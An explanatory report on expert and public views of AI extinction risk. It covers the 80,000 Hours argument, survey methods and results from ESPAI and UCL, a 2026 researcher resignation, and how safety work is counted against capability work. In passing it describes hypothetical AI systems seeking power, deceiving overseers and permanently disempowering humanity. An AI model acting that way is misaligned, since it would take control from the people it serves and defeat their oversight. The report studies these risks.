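# AI extinction and catastrophe: what experts and the public think, and how safety work compares with capability work

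## What is claimed, and what do the terms mean?

The leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies aim to build systems that outperform people at nearly every mental task. Some researchers, including some at those companies, think such systems could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from people. Two factual claims usually accompany this worry: that many experts and much of the public share it, and that far fewer people and far less money go into making AI safe than into making it more capable. Advocates of AI safety conclude from these claims that society does too little safety work.

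### The argument

*Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives a full version of the case in five claims. First, people will probably build advanced AI systems with long-term goals. Second, such systems may seek power, because resources and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. Third, they could succeed in disempowering humanity. Fourth, developers might build them without enough safeguards despite this risk. Fifth, work on the problem is neglected (few people do it) and tractable (more effort would make a difference).

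Public debate mostly uses a shorter version:

1. Many informed people give AI catastrophe a probability that is too high to ignore.
2. Little work goes into preventing it, compared with the work that brings it nearer.
3. So more people and money should go into prevention.

Surveys can measure what informed people believe about the chance of catastrophe, but not the chance itself, because there are no past AI extinctions to check forecasts against. Researchers can also count the people and money that go into prevention, once they have decided which work to include. Anyone who uses the phrase "brings it nearer" is also assuming that more capable AI means more danger.

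Neither measurement by itself establishes the conclusion. Extra money helps only if the work it funds would lower the risk, and 80,000 Hours lists several objections to its own case that question whether it would. Developers may solve the safety problems anyway while making AI useful. Future systems may differ so much from present ones that today's research does not apply to them. The problem may also be too hard to solve. Someone who holds any of these views can accept both premises and still see no reason to increase the budget.

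Setting priorities also requires a value judgement about how much a small cut in the chance of an enormous loss is worth, compared with what the same people and money could do elsewhere. A 1 percent chance of killing all 8.3 billion people alive comes to 83 million expected deaths. Many people would spend a good deal to avoid that, even if they cared only about people alive today. Others distrust such calculations when the probability rests on opinion alone.

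### Extinction, disempowerment and catastrophe

Extinction means no human being remains alive. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of a book that predicts this outcome, told CNN that he means "literally everyone on the planet dying" (report carried by Scripps News).

Permanent disempowerment means that people survive but lose control over their future and cannot regain it. Headlines often merge it with extinction. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) has "extinction" in its headline, but the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, whose view it reports, referred to a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". A person could expect that outcome and still think extinction unlikely. Most expert surveys combine the two in one question, and the term "extinction-level outcome" covers both.

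A catastrophe is a very large harm short of extinction, with no agreed threshold. Some studies set it at the death of a tenth of humanity, others at a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses. How much the difference between catastrophe and extinction matters depends partly on values. 80,000 Hours, in *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, compares a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everybody. The second war is about 1 percent worse for someone who counts only people now alive, but far worse for someone who also counts future generations, because it prevents them from ever existing.

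The threshold also changes what a probability means. An imaginary forecaster might give a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone, a 3 percent chance that people survive without mass deaths but permanently lose control, a 6 percent chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity and the survivors recover, and a 90 percent chance that nothing so bad happens.

| Question | The forecaster's answer |
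|---|---|
| Will AI kill everyone? | 1% |
| Will AI kill everyone or permanently end human control? | 4% |
| Will AI kill at least a tenth of humanity? | 7% |
| Will any of these things happen? | 10% |

The forecaster's beliefs are the same in every row. A newspaper could truthfully report any of the four numbers as this person's "chance of AI catastrophe". Two forecasters who seem to disagree by a factor of ten may just have answered different questions.

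### Capability work and safety work

Capability work is research, engineering and spending aimed mainly at making AI systems able to do more. AI safety work aims mainly at reducing harm from them. Both definitions include "mainly" because some activities serve both aims.

Training a model to follow instructions is the standard example. In pretraining, a language model first learns to predict what comes next in a huge body of text. It can then continue a passage fluently but does not reliably answer questions or carry out requests. Developers therefore train it further, on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own outputs, until it tends to do what the user asked. One commentator quoted in Gizmodo called this process "more an art than a science" and said many things can go wrong in it.

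Training a model to follow instructions can reasonably be classed as either safety work or capabilities work. Following instructions is one of the most basic aims of alignment, the branch of safety work that tries to make an AI system's behaviour match human intentions, and developers can use the same methods to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. But a model that follows instructions also completes more tasks, and customers will pay for it.

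How a count classifies borderline work can affect the result more than anything else. Imagine a company with 100 researchers, of whom 80 work on pretraining, 15 train models to follow instructions and 5 study how a model might deceive its overseers. If the 15 count as capability staff, the capability-to-safety ratio is 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. If they count as safety staff, it is 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. Some counts also include AI governance, computer security, content moderation and ordinary reliability testing, while others leave them out.

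This overlap also provides much of the support for the objection that safety will be solved "by default". If companies already have commercial reasons to make models follow instructions, they will do some safety work without any appeal to extinction. Safety researchers and their critics disagree about whether that work would still be effective for a system cleverer than its trainers.

### How to read a survey number

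A survey's sample is the people who answer it. Their answers support conclusions mainly about the population they were drawn from. Researchers who publish at AI conferences, staff of AI companies, and the public are three different populations.

The response rate is the share of invited people who answer a survey. A low rate skews the results when the people who answer think differently from those who do not. This is called non-response bias. Suppose researchers invite 1,000 people, of whom 200 are worried about extinction and 800 are not. If 30 percent of the worried people and 10 percent of the others reply, the survey collects 60 worried answers and 80 unworried ones. Worried people make up 43 percent of the answers but 20 percent of those invited. The bias could also run the other way if worried people were too busy or too wary to reply.

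Averages also need care, because answers about extinction tend to vary widely. Suppose five people give the chance of an extinction-level outcome as 0, 1, 5, 10 and 80 percent. The median, or middle answer, is 5 percent, and the mean, or sum divided by five, is 19.2 percent. Most of the gap comes from one person. If the 80 became 20, the mean would drop to 7.2 percent and the median would stay at 5. The median ignores how extreme the highest and lowest answers are, while a few very high estimates can pull up the mean. This makes the mean misleading if those few people are careless, but useful if they know something. A third summary is the share of people at or above some level. Here 40 percent of people give at least a 10 percent chance, which sounds more alarming than a median of 5 percent, although both describe the same five answers.

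Probability estimates can also be conditional or unconditional. A conditional estimate assumes that something else happens first. Someone might give a 50 percent chance that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives within ten years, a 20 percent chance of catastrophe in that period if it does, and no chance of catastrophe otherwise. Their unconditional estimate for those ten years is then half of 20 percent, or 10 percent. Comparing one person's conditional estimate with another's unconditional one can make them seem to disagree when they don't, or hide a real disagreement. Comparing estimates with different time limits can mislead in the same way, because the risk of catastrophe by 2030 can't be larger than the risk of it ever happening.

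### The public debate, from 2023 to 2026

80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, but the subject stayed mostly among specialists until 2023. On 30 May that year, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research and advocacy group, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A short accompanying explanation said the statement was meant to make severe risks easier to discuss and to show experts who took them seriously how many others did too.

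The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement when it was released. They included the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, also signed, as did Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) adds that the organisers verified signatures by email or personal contact, and that no leader of Meta had signed. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* pointed out that Yann LeCun, who was then at Meta and had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, had not signed.

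The list of signatories is good evidence that leading people in the field shared the concern, but poor evidence of how common it was, because it doesn't count those who read the petition and declined to sign. The sentence they signed also gives no probability, date or policy, so someone who put the risk at one in a thousand could sign it as comfortably as someone who put it at one in two.

The question reached a far larger audience in September 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, resigned from Anthropic after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* in the Hindustan Times quotes his account at length. He said many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic understood them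 but raced anyway because it did not trust anyone else to act responsibly. He thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving model capabilities.

Fortune (2026) noted that other researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings, mostly about OpenAI. This time, current employees publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, endorsed the claim and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", a wider category than Hubinger's, and said that concern rises with seniority. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted all three men. They feared superintelligence that arises when AI systems take over the work of improving AI. Hubinger called the risk from present models low, and Coxon told CNN that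 there was "no risk of extinction" right now, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the next day. Within days, leaders of rival AI companies had called for slower development, and Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. President Trump said a "strong and smart" president was the only guardrail the United States needed, and China dismissed the American executives' concerns as "fearmongering".

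Critics first accused AI companies of exaggerating the power of their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would protect them from competitors. That explanation fits Coxon poorly, since he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. It is harder to rule out for people who still work at AI companies, although they could be sincere and still be wrong.

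The more substantial criticism concerned evidence. Heidy Khlaaf, who used to work on safety at OpenAI and is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told CNN that scientific claims must be open to disproof. Eric Xing, who teaches machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University and holds a doctorate in microbiology, asked for a chain of physical evidence. He argued that making and spreading a lethal virus takes far more than designing one, and that law enforcement and control of supplies have kept chemical weapons rare even though blueprints for them have been public for years. Soares replied that the missing details matter little because a self-improving AI would find methods no human had thought of, a kind of argument Xing called "handwaving".

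A forecaster who can't predict the moves in a chess game can still have good reason to expect a much stronger player to win, but only after seeing that player win before, and nobody has seen a superintelligence do anything. The forecasts are also hard to test. If a forecaster puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10 percent and it doesn't happen, that barely counts against the forecaster, who already put the chance of survival at 90 percent.

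Coxon and Marks's claims about their colleagues are much easier to check. The claims are that "the people building AI" believe this and that senior staff believe it more. Both are about how widely a group holds an opinion, but neither man gave numbers. Coxon added that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press but admit to fear in private. If he is right, public statements understate the concern, and anonymous surveys of researchers should be a better guide to it than petitions or resignations.

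## What chance of catastrophe do AI researchers give?

Anonymous surveys of AI experts on this subject go back to 2012. In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts. Müller and Bostrom explain in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that they wanted to find out how opinion was distributed, because some people worried about superintelligent AI arriving within decades while others thought it was science fiction.

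About 170 people replied. They expected superintelligence within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence, which the questionnaire defined as machines able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. On average they gave about a one in three chance that this would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity.

The average chance given to an "extremely bad" result, defined in the questionnaire as existential catastrophe, was 18 percent across all respondents but 8 percent in the group drawn from a list of the hundred most-cited AI researchers. Two of the other groups came from conferences on the philosophy of AI and on artificial general intelligence. People who attend such conferences have usually thought about these outcomes already, and some attend because they find them likely. The overall average therefore depended on how many respondents came from each group. A better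 survey would invite people by a rule unrelated to their opinions about risk.

### How the Expert Survey on Progress in AI works

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) uses such a rule, inviting people who have recently published at leading AI venues. Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The first two rounds covered NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. The 2023 round added three more conferences and a journal, and its invitation list had 20,066 addresses, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

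AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace's reply to criticisms of the method, describes how the team tries to get replies from people who don't care about AI risk. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention danger. The team wrote to each author individually, sent several reminders and paid respondents about 50 dollars. Before the survey went out, test respondents worked through it aloud so the team could hear how they understood each question.

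Most questions go to only a random subset of respondents, which keeps the survey short. Of the people who saw a typical question, 96 percent answered it. Some readers have wrongly concluded that most people skipped a question because it had only a few hundred answers in a survey of thousands.

Random assignment also lets AI Impacts test how its wording affects answers. Two large random groups should hold about the same opinions on average. If they get slightly different versions of a question and their answers differ a lot, the difference must come mostly from the wording.

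### The extinction questions

Every respondent gets two questions that mention extinction. In the first, here called the long-run value question, respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point and divide 100 percent among five possible effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". ESPAI's definition of HLMI is more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's because it requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

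The second question comes near the end, in one of three versions. Each begins "What probability do you put on" and asks about something causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ in the cause named and in whether there is a time limit.

| Question | What must happen | Conditional? |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run value | HLMI has an "extremely bad" long-run effect | Yes, on HLMI existing |
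| General | "Future AI advances" cause extinction or similar disempowerment | No |
| Loss of control | "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causes it | No |
| Hundred-year | "Future AI advances" cause it "within the next 100 years" | No, but it has a time limit |

The loss-of-control question is about the chance that people fail to control AI and that this failure leads to extinction or disempowerment. A hurried reader could easily misread it and estimate how likely that outcome is once control has already failed, which would give a higher number.

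Some evidence suggests that the wording pushed the answers up. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the loss-of-control estimate should not exceed the general one. Yet in both 2022 and 2023 the median was 10 percent on the loss-of-control question and 5 percent on the general one. This gap may be partly chance, because different people answered the two questions, and when many answers are exactly 5 or 10 percent, a few people can determine the median. But the 2023 mean was also about three percentage points higher for loss of control. Some people may have misread the question, or naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

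None of the four questions is about extinction alone. AI Impacts lists this among the survey's main weaknesses and notes that some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their written explanations. The survey therefore doesn't support a headline such as "researchers give a 5 percent chance of human extinction".

### Results from 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts collected answers to its latest survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the number of respondents in all four rounds. The other 2024 figures here come from Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, which gives separate results only for the general question.

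| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% | 10% |
| Long-run value question | median 5% | median 5% | median 5% | – |
| General question | not asked | median 5% | median 5%, mean 16.2% | median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Loss-of-control question | not asked | median 10% | median 10%, mean 19.4% | – |
| Hundred-year question | not asked | not asked | median 5%, mean 14.4% | – |

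*Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, agrees with Portfolio's account. It gives a mean of 18 percent and a median of 10 percent from 1,489 answers. Portfolio reports the same number of answers for the three direct questions combined, with a mean of 18.2 percent. In this combined group, 51 percent of people gave at least a 10 percent chance, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

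The 2024 response rate was about 10 percent. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. If mistaken invitations were as common among people who didn't reply as among those who did, about 15,300 of the addresses belonged to the right people, and about 10 percent of them replied. Dividing 1,580 by 19,874 gives only 8 percent because the full list presumably still contains many mistaken invitations.

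Researchers disagree widely about the risk. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, used the 1,321 answers to the 2023 general question as a human baseline. The middle 90 percent of those answers ran from 0 to 70 percent, and the standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from the mean, was 23 percentage points. The median of 5 percent is therefore a poor description of what most researchers think. Some regard the danger as negligible, while a sizeable minority consider catastrophe one of the more likely outcomes this century.

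Many researchers see a chance of both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes from AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 68 percent of respondents to the 2023 survey thought high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) more likely to have good effects than bad ones. Of these, 48 percent still gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among those who thought bad effects more likely, 59 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely good outcome. A researcher can expect AI to go well and still think the chance of disaster is too high.

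### Why the median doubled

The median answer to the general question rose from 5 to 10 percent between 2023 and 2024, while the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. Both increases could reflect a small change in opinion. People answer this sort of question in round numbers and hardly ever say 7 percent, so a small shift in answers can move the median from 5 to 10.

Suppose that of 100 researchers, 30 answer 1 percent, 22 answer 5 percent, 22 answer 10 percent and 26 answer 50 percent. In order from lowest to highest, the 50th and 51st answers are both 5 percent, so the median is 5 percent. The mean is 16.6 percent. If four of the researchers who answered 5 percent change their answer to 10 percent, the median doubles to 10 percent, but the mean rises only to 16.8 percent.

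The real 2024 result was nearly as sensitive to who responded. Of the 1,489 answers to the direct questions, about 760 (51 percent) were 10 percent or higher, and about 730 were lower. If around 30 more of the worried researchers had ignored the invitation, the median of the combined answers would have dropped below 10 percent, probably to 5.

The mean is a better guide to how much opinion moved, but it is uncertain too. If about half of the 1,489 people got the general question, as in 2023, and their answers were as spread out as before, chance would often shift the difference between the two means by a point in either direction. The mean rose by 2.1 points, so the true rise could be anywhere from almost nothing to about four points. A change in who replied could also explain some of the rise, since the response rate fell from 15 to 10 percent. The surveys don't show that researchers became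 twice as worried in a year.

### Pace, safety research and other concerns

Half of researchers give at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, but most do not want slower progress. AI Impacts asked respondents which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. In 2024, 34 percent chose a faster pace than the current one, 29 percent the current pace, and 34 percent a slower one. Support for a "much slower" pace grew from 5 to 9 percent.

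Several beliefs could reconcile the risk estimates with the answers about pace. A researcher may think that slowing down would let a less careful country or company take the lead, that AI will save many lives through medical advances, or that dangerous systems are too far off for the pace of the next five years to matter. The general question about risk has no time limit, so someone who fears a catastrophe in 2150 can reasonably want faster progress now.

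Respondents agree much more about safety research. In 2024, 72 percent wanted society to give it more or much more priority than it gets now. AI Impacts defines safety research broadly, as AI-related research that aims primarily to minimise the risks of AI systems rather than to improve their capabilities. Its examples include making models easier for people to interpret, proving mathematically that software behaves as intended, studying long-term existential risk, and policy research on how the public can benefit most from AI. The 72 percent could therefore include respondents who want more work on biased or unreliable models but have no interest in extinction risk.

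Each answer also depends on what the respondent believes about current effort. AI Impacts did not tell people how many researchers or dollars safety work gets, and someone who overestimates the total may want less than someone who knows the true figure. Even so, the result is more useful for the funding debate than the probability estimates, because AI Impacts asked directly about priorities and respondents didn't have to put a number on an event that has never happened.

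Near-term harms worried more people than the loss of human control did. The survey listed scenarios for the next thirty years and asked how much concern each deserved. These are the shares who said "substantial" or "extreme" concern in 2024, according to Portfolio:

| Scenario | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| AI makes false information, such as deepfakes, easier to spread | 83% |
| Large-scale manipulation of public opinion | 77% |
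| Dangerous groups get powerful tools such as engineered viruses; authoritarian rulers control their populations; inequality grows | 69–72% |
| A powerful AI has badly set goals | 46% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 43% |

The ranking partly reflects the thirty-year time limit and how likely each harm is. Deepfakes already exist, so a person can be nearly certain that they will do harm while giving a machine takeover only a small chance. Still, the ranking rules out reading the headline median to mean that the typical AI researcher regards extinction as the main problem with AI. At the same time, AI Impacts found in 2023 that at least a third of respondents thought each of its eleven scenarios, including the more exotic ones, deserved substantial or extreme concern.

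### The gap between two dates for the same thing

ESPAI respondents also forecast when machines will be able to do everything people do, which the survey calls high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In the 2016 round, the combined forecast was a 50 percent chance of HLMI by 2061. That date moved to 2059 in the 2022 round, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024, which shortened the expected wait from 45 years to 18.

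Other respondents get a slightly different question, about when every occupation will be fully automatable. In 2024 their 50 percent date was 2098, 56 years after the date for HLMI. This gap is very hard to explain, because an occupation is a collection of tasks. Machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every occupation, so full automation should be possible no later than HLMI. Slow adoption by employers can't account for the delay, since both questions are about when automation becomes feasible.

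The gap between the forecasts for "every task" and "every occupation" shrank from more than a century in 2022 to 69 years in 2023. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, wondered whether respondents really expected AI that does everything better than people to go mostly unused for generations. AI Impacts doesn't claim to know the reason for the gap, but it thinks differences in definition and wording contribute. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of the tasks computers are already good at, while "every occupation" makes them think of nurses, plumbers and judges.

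AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* treats the two questions as different ways of asking about one event and combines the answers. It suggests summarizing researchers' views as a 20 percent chance that full automation is feasible by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. This is less misleading than giving a single year, but averaging the answers doesn't resolve the inconsistency between them.

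The same people gave the extinction estimates, so their unstable answers about dates are a reason for caution. If a small change of wording can move a forecast by half a century, a shift in the extinction median from 5 to 10 percent between two survey rounds deserves little weight. But the extinction answers seem steadier. In 2023 the medians for all four questions were 5 or 10 percent, and the median for the general question stayed at 5 percent between 2022 and 2023, while the HLMI date moved 12 years earlier.

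### Do the questions lead people towards catastrophe?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, made the best-known criticism of the survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argued that asking about the probability of extinction inherently promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. Such a question implies that the probability is worth estimating, and someone who had never considered it may feel that zero would be a foolish answer.

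AI Impacts replies that the results hold up across several framings. Half of respondents also rated everyday problems such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction. The long-run value question is the most useful check, because it covers good and bad outcomes equally and still produced a median of 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

This is a good reply to the charge that one slanted question produced the result, but a weaker reply to the broader worry that any mention of extinction raises the number, because all four questions mention it. In the long-run value question, people divide 100 percent between five boxes. They tend to put something in each, so an answer of 5 percent in the last box could well reflect that habit. The question also asks researchers to assume HLMI, so those who doubt it will ever exist can't lower their answers to reflect that doubt. Surveys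 that let researchers name their own concerns avoid prompting them about extinction, and a University College London survey of this kind found that very few put existential risk first.

A related criticism is that people say "5 percent" when they mean "very unlikely". Someone who thinks in whole percentages may not consider one in a million as an answer. Karger and colleagues (2023) found evidence for this in a forecasting study. They gave one group examples of rare events, such as the roughly 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". The group's answers were almost a million times lower than answers given as percentages.

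AI Impacts replies that a person who means 0.0001 percent and feels obliged to give a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10, 20 or 50 percent, which can hardly all be attempts to write a tiny number. Those who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave similar or slightly higher estimates than the rest, although more thought should reduce confusion about small numbers. These points are sensible, but they don't explain why the format changed the answers so enormously in the experiment. A future round of the survey could test whether the format affects AI researchers' answers by giving half of them the "1 in X" version.

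### The researchers who did not answer

Nine out of ten people invited in 2024 did not reply, so non-response bias could be large. A reader called lilly had already raised this problem in a comment under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024). Lilly argued that many AI researchers don't seem very concerned about AI risk, and that these researchers may not have opened the survey and would probably have answered differently.

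Self-selection can have large effects. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University that adapted ESPAI's general question for people who had chosen to attend an event about AI risk. Before the event, their mean estimate was 50.5 percent, about three times the researchers' mean in 2023. Self-selection explains only part of the gap, because the audience was not made up of AI researchers, the wording differed slightly and more than two years had passed. The result still suggests how high ESPAI's mean might have been if most of its respondents had been people with a strong interest in AI risk.

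In 2024, about 760 researchers with papers at leading venues gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The most extreme assumption is that everyone who did not answer would have given a lower chance. In that case, the 760 represent roughly 4 percent of the 19,874 invitations, or 5 percent after leaving out the estimated number of mistaken invitations.

The 4 percent figure is a lower bound on the share of researchers who are worried, rather than an estimate of it. The share would be that low only if every worried researcher on the list had replied and fewer than one in 25 of the others had. If all the researchers who didn't reply were worried, which is about equally implausible, the share would be 96 percent. Narrowing that range requires some evidence, beyond the response rate, of how strongly researchers' opinions affected whether they replied.

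If researchers who would answer 10 percent or more were twice as likely to reply as the others, a true share of 34 percent would have produced the observed 51 percent. If they were three times as likely, the true share would be 26 percent. For the true share to be 4 percent, they would have to be about 26 times as likely to reply.

| How much likelier worried researchers were to reply | Share of all invited researchers giving at least 10% |
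|---|---|
| Equally likely | 51% |
| 2 times | 34% |
| 3 times | 26% |
| 26 times | 4% |

AI Impacts offers several reasons to think the true bias is small, mostly from the 2023 round. The invitation didn't mention risk, so most people decided whether to take part without knowing that extinction would come up. A few may have recognised Grace's name or her links to the AI safety community. But when she varied the logos and affiliations on the 2022 invitations, any differences in response rates looked like noise, though she stresses that this was not a careful experiment.

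Respondents didn't quit when they reached the extinction questions either. In 2023, 95 percent of those who answered any question finished the survey. AI Impacts calculated that the median answer would still have been 5 percent if the 5 percent who quit had all been the least worried people and the least worried 5 percent of the rest had skipped the question.

The most persuasive evidence that the survey did not mainly attract worried researchers comes from respondents with little interest in the subject. AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "a little" or "very little" gave the same median as everyone else, 5 percent, and they seem unlikely to have spent 15 minutes on a survey out of fear of extinction. Only 10.3 percent of respondents called the subject a particular interest, which suggests that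 professional safety researchers made up at most about a tenth of the sample.

AI Impacts also found that women replied at about two thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, so their underrepresentation probably raised the risk estimates slightly. People who had done their undergraduate studies in Asia also replied less often than average, but they gave higher estimates, so their underrepresentation lowered the overall figures. Some researchers refuse to take part because they dislike this sort of survey. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined a link to explain why, and two of the twelve who used it cited, among other reasons, the consequences they expected such research to have. Twelve people out of many thousands are too few to show how common such objections are.

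A response rate of 10 or 15 percent is not unusual for this kind of survey. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26 percent, but the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was only about 10 percent. A low rate is therefore not a sign of carelessness, but the researchers who didn't respond may still hold very different views from those who did.

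These checks make it very unlikely that safety enthusiasts account for the 5 percent median of 2023. They give much less support to the 10 percent median of 2024, which depends on about 30 people. If worried researchers were even modestly more likely to reply, that would be enough to produce the 10 percent figure.

### Staff of the leading AI companies

ESPAI's sample is drawn from people who have published at certain venues, and the companies that build the most advanced models now publish less at them. AI Impacts acknowledges that researchers at these companies are probably underrepresented in the 2024 sample. The survey therefore can't test Coxon's claim that "the people building AI" think it could kill everyone, or Samuel Marks's claim that concern rises with seniority.

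It isn't clear which way this biases the result. Employees may know about capabilities and failures that others haven't seen, which could make them more or less worried. Their choice to work at these companies suggests they don't think the work is unacceptably dangerous, but some took their jobs to reduce the danger. In the 2023 data, AI Impacts compared respondents in industry with those in universities and found a median of at least 5 percent in both groups. That is somewhat reassuring, though "industry" also includes people who build shopping recommendations or hospital software.

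The answers are also old for this field. AI Impacts published them 21 months after collecting them, and by then AI agents had begun doing a good part of the research at some of these companies. Researchers' opinions may have changed a lot since December 2024, and only another round of the survey would show how much.

### Are AI researchers any good at predicting this?

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* warns that AI experts are not experts in forecasting. Forecasting extinction requires guesses about politics, economics, warfare and human behaviour over many decades, and most respondents have no training in any of these. AI Impacts adds that the answers differ so widely that most respondents must be fairly inaccurate, whatever the right number is.

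Averaging many guesses can help because errors in opposite directions cancel out. This works well when people guess the weight of an ox, because their mistakes are separate. But AI researchers read the same papers and follow the same arguments online, so many of them could be wrong in the same direction, and asking more of them would not correct that shared error.

AI Impacts makes two arguments for listening to the researchers anyway. One is that the survey disproves a claim people used to make, that nobody who works in AI takes existential risk seriously. If the claim were true, the public could reasonably feel reassured. This argument holds even if every respondent forecasts badly, because it concerns what researchers believe.

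The other argument for using these estimates is that guesses are unavoidable. Whether a government restricts AI or leaves it alone, it is acting on a guess about how large the risk is, and the rough estimates of thousands of well-informed people may be better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. This is a fair reply to people who want to ignore the estimates altogether, but it compares researchers only with people who have made no explicit estimate. Forecasters with measured records of accuracy on other questions gave much lower estimates of the chance of extinction from AI when Karger and colleagues asked them.

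## Do other surveys of researchers and safety specialists agree?

ESPAI asks researchers how likely an extinction-level outcome is. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only about 3 percent wrote about existential risk, which the team defined as fear that advanced AI could do catastrophic or irreversible harm. Six months later, 51 percent of ESPAI's respondents gave extinction or similar disempowerment at least a 10 percent chance. Both results could be true of the same people, since a researcher can give extinction a 10 percent chance and still worry more about something else.

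### The University College London survey

For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) contacted 99,516 randomly chosen people who had AI papers on a preprint site, where researchers post work before peer review. This list was broader than ESPAI's and included scientists who use AI as a tool in other fields and social scientists who study its effects.

The team offered no payment. Its stated response rate of 7.6 percent includes everyone who started the survey, but only about 5,300 people, or 5.3 percent of those invited, finished it. The analysis covers 4,260 of them. Non-response bias is therefore at least as big a concern here as for ESPAI.

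The team sorted 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories, and one answer could count in up to three of them. These are the four most common worries and some of the less common ones:

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Loss of jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Inequality | 3.8% |
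| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Superintelligent or sentient systems | 2.0% |
| AI being unsafe, with no detail given | 1.6% |
| Human disempowerment | 1.0% |

Existential risk came sixteenth, at 3 percent, but its share depends on how the team drew the categories. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges that the 3 percent figure "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about the control or alignment of advanced AI. The five related categories in the table add up to 12 percent, which is an upper limit because some answers fall into more than one category and others don't belong in the total. For instance, the disempowerment category includes people who fear that automation will rob life of meaning.

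### Why the two results are compatible

A survey that lets people name only one worry doesn't record their other concerns. Malicious use was the most common answer, yet only about one respondent in ten gave it, and that doesn't mean the rest are unconcerned about it. Similarly, under 4 percent of UCL's respondents wrote about inequality, but around 70 percent of ESPAI's said it deserved substantial or extreme concern when they saw it on a list.

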